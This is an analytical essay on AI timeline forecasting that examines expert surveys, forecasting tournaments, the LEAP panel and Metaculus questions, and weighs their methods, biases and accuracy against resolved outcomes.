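When forecasts are averaged, the person with the shortest forecast pulls the 10% date forward, and the person with the longest pushes the 90% date back by centuries. The survey data seem to show the same effect. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in the 2016 wave, the median answers to the FAOL question were 50, 100 and 200 years for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. On the averaged curve, the 50% date was 122 years away, fairly close to the median, but the 10% date was only 20 years away because a minority gave very short forecasts. The 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 in the 2023 results is also an average, so it needs the same caution. It could mean that most researchers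 thought HLMI by then was a slim possibility, or that most dismissed it and a few thought it likely.

Tom Adamczewski revisited these choices in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (AI Impacts, 2024). He used medians instead of means and pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers, treating both as forecasts of the same event. The resulting curve reaches a probability of 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. His code is open, as *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced, so anyone can rerun the analysis with different assumptions.

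The median is more convenient than the mean because it gives the same answer whether a reader combines dates or probabilities. In the example above, the median is 30 years either way, but the mean of the three 50% dates is 80 years, while the mean probability reaches 50% in 31 years. However, the median discards information. If a fifth of researchers had good reasons to expect HLMI within five years, that would show up in the mean but not in the median.

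Pooling probably moved the date more than using medians did, because the choice between mean and median hardly affects the 50% date in the example. The pooled date of 2073 also lies between the original 2047 and 2116. Whether pooling is right depends on why those two dates differ. If the cause is a framing effect, both questions measure the same belief with some distortion, and a compromise between them is sensible. If respondents had different events in mind, 2073 isn't a forecast of either event.

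Researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 on the original analysis, but a 20% chance by 2048 on Adamczewski's. A forecaster who starts from the survey would therefore begin at odds of 1 to 1 or 1 to 4, depending on the analysis. Moving from the lower odds to the higher would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, which is more than most single observations about AI can supply.

### The people who did not reply

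Between 83% and 90% of the people AI Impacts invited to its last three waves didn't take part. A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) thought this spoiled the results. The reader argued that many AI researchers aren't very worried about AI, so they may never have opened the survey, and their answers would have been different.

Grace replies that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey of this size. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. She also thinks unconcerned researchers had little opportunity to select themselves out. The invitation didn't describe the questions, only about 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered one question reached the end.

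Her best evidence is that only 10.3% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who work on AI safety probably do respond more often, but their small share roughly limits how far they could distort the dates. Suppose everyone in that 10.3% gave an 80% chance of HLMI by 2047. For the overall average to be 50%, everyone else must have averaged 47%, so excluding the enthusiasts would lower the forecast by three percentage points.

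Grace also reports that, on the questions about human extinction, respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as the whole sample. This is a strong answer to critics of those questions, but it doesn't apply to the timeline questions, because people can agree about how dangerous AI is and disagree about when it will arrive.

AI Impacts learned about non-respondents mostly by looking up who they were. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate and expected HLMI considerably earlier than those with North American degrees. A sample that was representative of where researchers did their undergraduate degrees would have given an earlier date than 2047.

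None of this rules out nonresponse bias, because the response rate was so low. If the 15% who replied gave a 50% chance by some date and the other 85% would have said 40%, the true average would be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 40% = 41.5%. Sending more invitations would reduce the random error, which is already small with 1,714 answers, but would neither reveal nor reduce the bias. A better test, which Grace suggests, is to pay some people much more than $50 and see whether the additional respondents answer differently. AI Impacts has varied its payments to raise the response rate, but it has not yet measured bias this way.

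The test has become more important since she wrote, because her defence relies on the 2023 wave and the response rate fell by a third, to 10%, in the 2024 wave.

### Missing laboratories, forecasting skill and old answers

The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies. These companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names, and Portfolio reports that the survey team expects their researchers to be underrepresented. This probably makes the forecast later, assuming that people who work on the most advanced systems expect faster progress.

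Correcting the share of laboratory researchers in the sample would change the average little. Suppose they should make up ten percentage points more of the sample than they do, and that they would give an 80% chance by 2042 where the rest give 50%. The average would rise to 53%. The larger issue is that an average over authors gives 100 people who have seen unreleased models no more weight than any other 100 authors. A forecaster may reasonably give them more, though they also have money and reputation invested in rapid progress.

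Another complaint is that publishing papers about AI doesn't make anyone good at predicting it. Grace concedes most of this. She writes that experts' answers vary so much that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average, and that the numbers are rough estimates. She defends the survey because governments and companies act on some view of the future regardless, and the stated guesses of many informed people are usually better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. That is a good reason to run the survey, but whether to trust the 2042 date depends on how accurate such groups have been. The surveys' shorter-range predictions, some of which have come due, provide a partial test.

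The last problem is that the results can be old by the time they are published. Grace and colleagues' preprint gave the first results of the 2023 wave in January 2024, three months after the researchers answered. The 2024 wave took about 21 months, from December 2024 to September 2026. Its respondents answered before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR later found could do one-hour software tasks half the time, and before the models that reached 12 hours on the same measure a year after that. Grace defends publishing before peer review, arguing that survey results are worth much more early than late.

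The same researchers might give a date earlier than 2042 if surveyed today. The HLMI date moved five years earlier in the 14 months from October 2023 to December 2024. At that pace, it would have moved another seven or eight years by the time of publication, to about 2034 or 2035. An extrapolation from two points is too weak to use as a forecast, but it indicates how out of date the published number may be.

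### How much of the 13-year shift was news?

The HLMI date moved from 2060 to 2047 between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. Sarma and colleagues open their review with this shift as evidence that expert timelines have shortened. A few more mundane explanations need checking before a forecaster gives it much weight.

The most obvious objection is that AI Impacts changed whom it invited. It added four venues to the original two, and the number of respondents nearly quadrupled. If researchers at the new venues had always expected HLMI sooner, the date would have moved without anybody changing their mind. But Grace and colleagues compared the two groups within the 2023 wave and found that they had similar opinions. This largely answers the objection about venues. It doesn't show that the 2023 NeurIPS and ICML authors resembled the 2022 ones, and the field was growing fast.

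Chance is an unlikely explanation too. If opinion hadn't changed, a difference that large among people who had the fixed-probabilities format in both waves would arise by luck about once in 10,000 surveys (p = .0001). A shift as large as the 48-year one in FAOL would arise about once in 200. The researchers used Yuen's test, which compares averages after removing the most extreme answers, so a few answers of "1,000 years" can't have produced the result. Framing doesn't explain it either, because AI Impacts used both formats in both years, and even the later of the two 2023 dates was earlier than the combined date from 2022.

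So the researchers probably did change their minds, but it is less clear why, and some of the other answers changed surprisingly little. In both waves, AI Impacts asked in identical words about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay. On average, the predicted dates moved just one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. The share of researchers who said that progress in their own area had sped up over their career rose from 56% to 60%, still below the 67% of 2016.

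The 13-year shift for HLMI and the one-year shift for narrow tasks look more consistent when measured as a proportion of the wait. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL from 142 years to 93, both drops of 35%. For the narrow tasks, a date one year earlier means that the wait fell by a little over two years, because some 14 months had passed between the waves. Respondents expected most of these tasks within ten years. If a typical task was five years away in 2023, its wait had fallen by about 30%, and if it was eight years away, by about 20%. Researchers seem to have shortened all their expected waits by roughly a quarter to a third, which is about two years for a narrow task such as laundry and about 50 for the automation of all labour.

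AI Impacts called the interval between the 2022 and 2023 surveys "an eventful fourteen months". OpenAI launched ChatGPT, two open letters about AI risk drew wide attention, and governments began to discuss regulation. A forecaster who followed the news had seen all of this by October 2023 and had presumably revised their forecast already, so the survey adds only the reaction of people who understand the technology better. Suppose this forecaster thinks a reaction this strong had a 60% chance of occurring if AGI is coming by 2035 and a 45% chance if it isn't, since experts also get carried away by impressive products. The likelihood ratio is 1.33, which raises a 20% forecast to 25%. Someone who had ignored AI for the whole period would be right to revise their forecast further, because the survey would also be indirect evidence of the events themselves.

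The 2,778 respondents didn't form their views independently either, because they had all used ChatGPT and read the same headlines. If ChatGPT gave a misleading impression of how close HLMI was, it misled all of them, and no statistical test on their answers would detect the error.

The HLMI date moved by only one year in the six years before the summer of 2022, even though large language models arrived in that period. It then moved by 13 years in the next 14 months. Progress in AI wasn't that uneven, so many researchers probably hadn't thought hard about the question until ChatGPT made everyone around them talk about it. If so, part of the 13-year shift was a late response to older evidence, and a forecaster who had taken GPT-3 seriously in 2020 shouldn't count that part again.

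The five-year shift in forecasts between the 2023 and 2024 surveys is smaller, but in one respect it is better evidence, because the venues stayed the same and no single product transformed public attention in between. However, fewer people replied.

### Changes in the answers, not dates

The 2023 answers alone can give a 50% date of 2040, 2047, 2057, 2073 or 2116, depending on the format, the question and the method of averaging. Because these dates span 76 years, it makes little sense to copy any of them into a forecast, or to call a forecast wrong because it differs from "the expert median".

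Changes between waves are safer, because much of what distorts a single wave distorts the next one too. Suppose that a question's wording multiplies everyone's honest estimate of the wait by some factor m. If the honest wait falls from w₁ to w₂, the measured proportion is

(m × w₂) / (m × w₁) = w₂ / w₁

and m drops out. It doesn't drop out of a difference in years, which is why the same change of mind came out as 13 years on one question and 48 or so on the other. The reasoning only works if AI Impacts keeps the wording, the mix of formats and the method of averaging fixed, and if the people who don't reply differ from the rest in the same way each time.

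Comparing waves seems to work fairly well for recent surveys and badly for the first interval. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast waits for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) both fell by 35%. From 2023 to 2024, the wait for HLMI fell by a quarter and the wait for FAOL by a fifth. But from 2016 to 2022, the wait for HLMI fell by 18% while the wait for FAOL rose by 18%, although the wording was almost identical. Those two waves were much smaller, and perhaps opinion wasn't moving much. Forecasters should check that both questions agree before treating a change as real.

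A change should also be larger than the passage of time alone would produce. If AI Impacts put the same questions to researchers from the same venues in December 2026 and the HLMI date was still 2042, the wait would have fallen from 18 years to 16 without anyone becoming more optimistic about progress. If the wait had kept shrinking by a quarter every 14 months, it would be 11 years, and the date would be 2037. Given what models have learned to do since the end of 2024, an answer near 2037 would surprise few people and should move a forecast very little. An answer of 2042 would be more informative, because it would mean that two years of rapid progress had not changed when researchers expected HLMI.

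## Expert and forecaster panels scored against outcomes

Many predictions about AI from past decades can now be scored, though a forecast of HLMI in 2042 cannot. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, gathered 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They reported that experts contradicted each other, and that their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from old predictions that had already failed. Among both experts and non-experts, the most common prediction was that AI lay 15 to 25 years ahead.

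Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the error to a badly built and misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their public data don't record who was an expert, so the study can't show whether expertise helps with forecasting.

The clustering at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that error, but it is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it looks. A forecaster who always gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in the next year will always have a median 20 years away. But at that rate, 60 years would pass without AI only one time in eight, so a long wait is a reason to lower the yearly chance.

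Published predictions also overrepresent optimists. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* attributes this to optimists about AI being more likely to become experts in it and optimistic predictions being more likely to be published. Donald Michie's survey of computer scientists in the 1970s fits this explanation. The few well-known public predictions from before 1980 were too early, but Michie's survey collected about ten times as many predictions, and most respondents thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. AI Impacts guesses that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but still fairly informative.

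### The 2022 tournament

Choosing the forecasters and questions before anyone knows the answers makes for a better test. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Superforecasters are people whose forecasts have scored as unusually accurate on resolved questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research by Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters stayed accurate for several years, although the questions were about geopolitics.

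As Hadshar explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, participants worked through four stages, refining their forecasts in teams and competing to win prizes with persuasive written reasons. For distant questions, the Institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers, because waiting until as late as 2100 to pay them would be impractical.

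By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. MATH is a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages.

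| Result that occurred | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The last column gives a likelihood ratio that compares the two groups as if each were a hypothesis. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to 65, which would be very strong evidence for the experts. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, and a forecaster who had known that in advance would not have found any of them very surprising. The combined evidence therefore probably favors the experts' view of AI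 by a factor much closer to 4 than to 65.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote afterwards that many other superforecasters suspected the recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. They also seem to have underestimated spending. Scott Alexander pointed out that their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run up to 2024 was $35 million, while GPT-4 had apparently cost about $60 million.

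The superforecasters' caution made them more accurate than the experts on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the climate experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The specialists also expected more progress than the superforecasters did on AI, but there their forecasts were closer to the outcomes.

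Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the group's median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians showed no advantage over extending the trend. The Institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The AI benchmark questions fit neither description, so the result doesn't show that extending the trend would have predicted them well.

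The tournament also produced dates that nobody can score yet. One question was when a single AI system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046, but only nine AI experts answered.

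These forecasts changed a good deal with the wording of the question. The superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, but in an unpaid survey after the tournament they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Those answers might be defensible because the definitions differ. In the same follow-up survey, however, the AI experts gave two answers that contradict each other. They gave a 15% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 when the question used the term "transformative AI" for this, but a 5% chance by 2100 when the question mentioned only growth. The probability by 2100 can't be lower, because that period includes the years up to 2070.

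Discussion didn't bring the two groups together either. Over the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' dates for the four-part AI system shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' dates grew by 35%. Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement with other good forecasters, so the superforecasters' convergence is weak evidence that they were right.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a shorter-range test by asking 421 people to forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so the group was much more bullish than the superforecasters of 2022.

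Five questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench tests open-ended machine-learning engineering, on a scale where 1 is a human expert baseline. SWE-bench Verified uses real programming problems, Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, OSWorld tests simple computer use, and FrontierMath uses very hard mathematics problems. Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

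| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The 80% intervals were well calibrated, with 81% of the 684 usable ones containing the result across the five benchmarks. However, only about a third of respondents gave usable intervals, and there were only five results, all from one year. The share of OSWorld intervals that contained the result may also be slightly off, because the benchmark's result changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI wrote its analysis.

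The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among respondents who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it. The combined median of 40% fell between the two. The 24% starting score was also doubtful, because it came from OpenAI's own testing and Epoch AI's highest result for o3 was 18.7%.

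The worst miss was on Cybench, where scores rose by 47 points and the median respondent had expected 27. Some respondents hadn't extrapolated the existing trend. Others thought laboratories would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny, which was a guess about company behaviour rather than model capability.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. A standard measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

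Brier score = (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 = 0.26

Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few for a firm conclusion, but the respondents were clearly less accurate on them than on benchmarks. They particularly underestimated how much a model could help a novice with biological weapons. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could score it.

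Respondents did worst on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% intervals included it. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even threefold growth from the correct base would have given only $19.2 billion. If growth was steady, revenue passed the $16 billion forecast in early August 2025.

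Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, up from about 0.4%, but only about 0.6% did. So people who had expected unusually fast progress overestimated the growth in public concern, although they had underestimated revenue growth. Their benchmark forecasts would not have revealed either error.

Those who expected HLMI by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but scored about the same. The mean scores were −0.014 for the early group and +0.059 for the later group, on a leaderboard that runs from about −6 to 2. A gap that small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.39).

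This tie is limited evidence. Because 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, most of the "long timelines" group had dates in the 2030s, and the survey barely tested people who expect HLMI in 2060. The two groups may also disagree less about benchmark scores than about what the scores mean. That is largely where Eli Lifland, a forecaster with short timelines, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, disagree, so both could predict next year's scores correctly and still have AGI forecasts decades apart.

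### Dated milestones from the researcher surveys

The narrower milestones in AI Impacts' surveys are awkward to settle in practice, although they should be easier to check than HLMI. Grace and colleagues told respondents to call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it in less than a year, whether or not the laboratory chose to. A milestone can therefore become feasible before anybody demonstrates it, and no judge decides when that happened.

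Respondents in the 2023 survey gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could fine-tune an open-source language model on its own, meaning adapt it to a task with further training. RE-Bench includes a fine-tuning task, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored above the human baseline on the benchmark by the end of 2025, though that evaluation used five tasks rather than METR's original seven. This milestone has very probably arrived early. The respondents gave the same date for building a payment processing site from scratch. Models that can complete half of 12-hour software tasks seem close to that milestone or past it, but a site that handles money has to be reliable, and a 50% success rate on METR's tasks doesn't show whether models can build one that is.

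*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reports a 2016 survey, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to write a good high-school essay by 2026 and drive a truck by 2027. ChatGPT and its successors were writing such essays by 2023, earlier than forecast. The truck-driving date has not yet passed, but respondents in 2022 and 2023 expected truck driving to be automated later than those in 2016 had. They also expected later automation for surgeons and retail salespeople, but earlier automation for AI researchers.

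About half of all milestones should arrive before their 50% dates, so an early arrival doesn't make a date wrong. Judging the surveys properly would take dozens of milestones with known outcomes.

The shift in dates between surveys can't replace such a count. Of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. This suggests that the 2016 researchers were too optimistic, but some of the 15 shifts may come from progress that had already happened. AI Impacts kept every 2016 task in the survey, including any that AI could already do, and its fitted curves start at zero, so a task that AI mastered in 2021 would still get a date after 2022.

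### LEAP's forecasts, and how quickly METR caught up

The Forecasting Research Institute has since built the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose forecasts it can score continually. LEAP began in June 2025 and surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public every month. The experts are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. In the first three rounds, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, about three times as long as AI Impacts asks its respondents to spend.

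The panel considered AGI in its eighth round, in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of each job's useful non-physical tasks, judged by 2025 performance, and cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

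The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert puts the date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

The 2050 date is not the median of a full timeline forecast, because it leaves out the 20% chance that agreement never comes this century. Multiplying by 80% gives

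20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065

and the curve crosses 50% around 2057. This is rough, since the median answers to two questions needn't belong to the same person. Still, it is about 15 years later than the HLMI date from AI Impacts' latest survey, even though LEAP's AGI needs no robots and may cost more than a human. The requirements that the system be on sale and that a majority of panelists agree may account for some of that.

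The panel's near-term forecasts have already met a test. LEAP asked for the longest task that any AI model would complete with 80% success on METR's benchmark by the end of 2026. Experts gave a median of 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before it closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. (Naam's figure of 4 hours for the same model would exceed all three forecasts.)

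A simple extrapolation would have given a higher forecast. The experts' median implies growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, or 1.18 doublings, in the 255 days from 20 April to the end of the year. That is one doubling every 216 days, slower than even METR's long-run rate of 196 days. At 131 days per doubling, the record would reach 5.8 hours by the end of December.

Their longer forecast implied an even sharper slowdown. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Growing from 1.5 hours at METR's slowest rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in August 2027. The experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on spending. The first few weeks provided evidence against one, but it was noisy because it came from one jump by one model.

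LEAP can also track how the same people's forecasts change. In its first round and again nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted AI's effect on society by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which credit cards rank at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which closed roughly half of the gap between the groups.

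Another LEAP forecast, of when AI will beat superforecasters, may come true early. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives LEAP's median dates as 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. ForecastBench compares AI forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. In July 2026 the Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably drawn level, but cautioned that the comparison extrapolates from two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim. The company says that AI models haven't equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, but that sample is small and the company has a business interest in the answer. Even if AI has drawn level, the forecast was about AI beating superforecasters, so it remains open until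 the Institute collects new human predictions.

### Questions about what other panelists will say

LEAP's AGI question depends on a panel vote, and an earlier question of that kind caused a dispute. The Institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario, and the Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

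Critics, including the blogger titotal, objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Two people who expected 30% of panelists to choose a scenario would both have answered 30%, even if one was 51% sure of that share and the other 99% sure. The Institute agreed and rewrote its report to say that experts expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The size of the error depends on how divided the panel would be. Let p be the probability of rapid progress, a the share of panelists who would recognise it if it came, and b the share who would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. A panelist's expected vote share is then

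share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If the panel always voted unanimously and correctly, a would be 100%, b would be 0%, and the share would equal p. If a is 60%, a share of 23% implies that p is about 8% when b is 20%, but about 33% when b is 5%. The panelists' answers alone don't show which values of a and b are correct.

The AGI question avoids this mistake by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, which is an event with a yes-or-no answer. But the forecast still combines a belief about machines with a belief about how quickly experts will concede that AGI has arrived. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 could answer 2045 if they expect their colleagues to be slow to agree. The Institute plans to run LEAP until 2028, so nobody will be left to vote unless it extends the panel by decades.

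Such questions remain in use because the alternatives also have drawbacks. A list of tests, like the one that includes *Montezuma's Revenge*, is easy to judge but may have little to do with AGI, and Bostrom's opinion is only one person's.

### From one-year benchmarks to distant dates

The tournament gives little evidence that short-range accuracy carries over to long-range questions, and so little reason to adopt the AGI dates of the forecasters who best predicted recent benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. However, the long-range estimates were about catastrophes, not AGI dates, and the accuracy scores combined AI questions with others, such as hydrogen prices, so the result doesn't rule out a link within AI alone.

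The AI Digest results are weak evidence for either short or long AGI timelines, because forecasters in both groups expected fairly similar scores and some of those with long timelines don't think benchmarks matter much. The tournament's AI questions were more informative because superforecasters doubted that language models would keep improving quickly, and this doubt presumably contributed to their later dates for AGI.

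Suppose a forecaster had trusted the two groups equally in 2022. For Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050, the AI experts gave 46% and the superforecasters 20.5%, so the average was 33%. If the benchmark results favour the experts by a factor of 4, their weight rises from 50% to 80%, and the forecast becomes

0.8 × 46% + 0.2 × 20.5% = 41%

This fairly generous reading of the evidence produces only a moderate change, and the 46% comes from just five people. Reweighting can't take the forecast above 46%, but the experts also underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to move their own curve earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of experts and finds that all of them have moved their dates earlier in recent years, and that none looks especially reliable.

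Forecasts also seem to become less accurate the further ahead they look. The AI Digest respondents predicted one year ahead and came close on most benchmarks, while the tournament's participants predicted up to three years ahead and were badly surprised. The two groups held very different views of AI from the start, so the comparison can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of optimism. But a forecast for 2050 is eight times as far away as one for 2029, and nobody has scored a panel of AI forecasters over even ten years.

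The order in which questions resolve also makes people with short timelines look better than they should. Any early breakthrough can disprove a forecast of slow progress, but a forecast of AGI in 2032 can't be proved wrong until 2032. The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The AI experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, and someone who had trusted both groups equally should lower the experts' weight from 50% to 48%.

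## Metaculus and its forecast dates for general AI

Anyone can make a forecast on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and revise it on any day, whereas the organisers of the 2022 tournament and of LEAP chose their forecasters. Metaculus's two dates for general AI can therefore change quickly in response to news, but it is harder to know whose opinions they reflect.

### How many forecasts become one date

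On a date question, each forecaster builds a probability distribution from up to five adjustable curves, according to Metaculus' FAQ. Forecasters don't trade as they would in a prediction market. Leaderboards, tournament prizes and the wish to be right motivate them instead, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*.

A scoring rule should reward honest answers, and statisticians call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* begins with a naive rule that isn't proper, where the score is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely but states a probability q can expect a score of 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q). That is highest when q is 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The Brier score is proper, because the same person's expected score, 0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2q²,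 is lowest, and therefore best, when q is 80%. But even a proper rule gives little incentive on very distant questions. Metaculus has scheduled its weaker AI question to close in 2200, and a forecaster who expects the event in 2090 may not live to see the score.

To combine the forecasts, Metaculus numbers them from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest and weights each in proportion to e^√n. It publishes the median of the combined curve as its forecast date. About 1,900 people have answered the harder AI question. If all their forecasts still counted, the newest 60 or so would have half the weight and the newest 190 would have 90%, so a few dozen active people can move the date.

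The forecast can also move when nobody changes their mind. In a simplified example from the FAQ, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the community's median forecast is 70%. Cedar joins at 20%, which lowers the median to 60%, and when Bailey withdraws it falls to 50%.

### What the two questions require

Anthony (2020) posed the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. Metaculus once titled it *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, so older references to Metaculus's AGI date may mean this question. The harder question, on the "first general AI system", opened that August. Both require a single system to meet every criterion.

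| Question | Item | Do current systems meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Disputed |
| Weakly general | The Winograd Schema Challenge, where common sense decides what a pronoun refers to | Yes |
| Weakly general | A 75th-percentile score on the mathematics part of the SAT, from images of the pages | Yes |
| Weakly general | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Apparently untested in a general system |
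| General | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Not established |
| General | Controlling a robot that assembles a detailed model car from instructions | Not established |
| General | A 90% average on MMLU | Very probably |
| General | 90% on the APPS programming problems, with one attempt at each | Very probably |

The Loebner test is a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick claimed that GPT-4.5 had passed an equivalent test, GPT-3 had met the Winograd item and GPT-4 the SAT item, leaving only the Atari game (Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) summarises his post). He cited three different models, although a newer one could presumably do all three.

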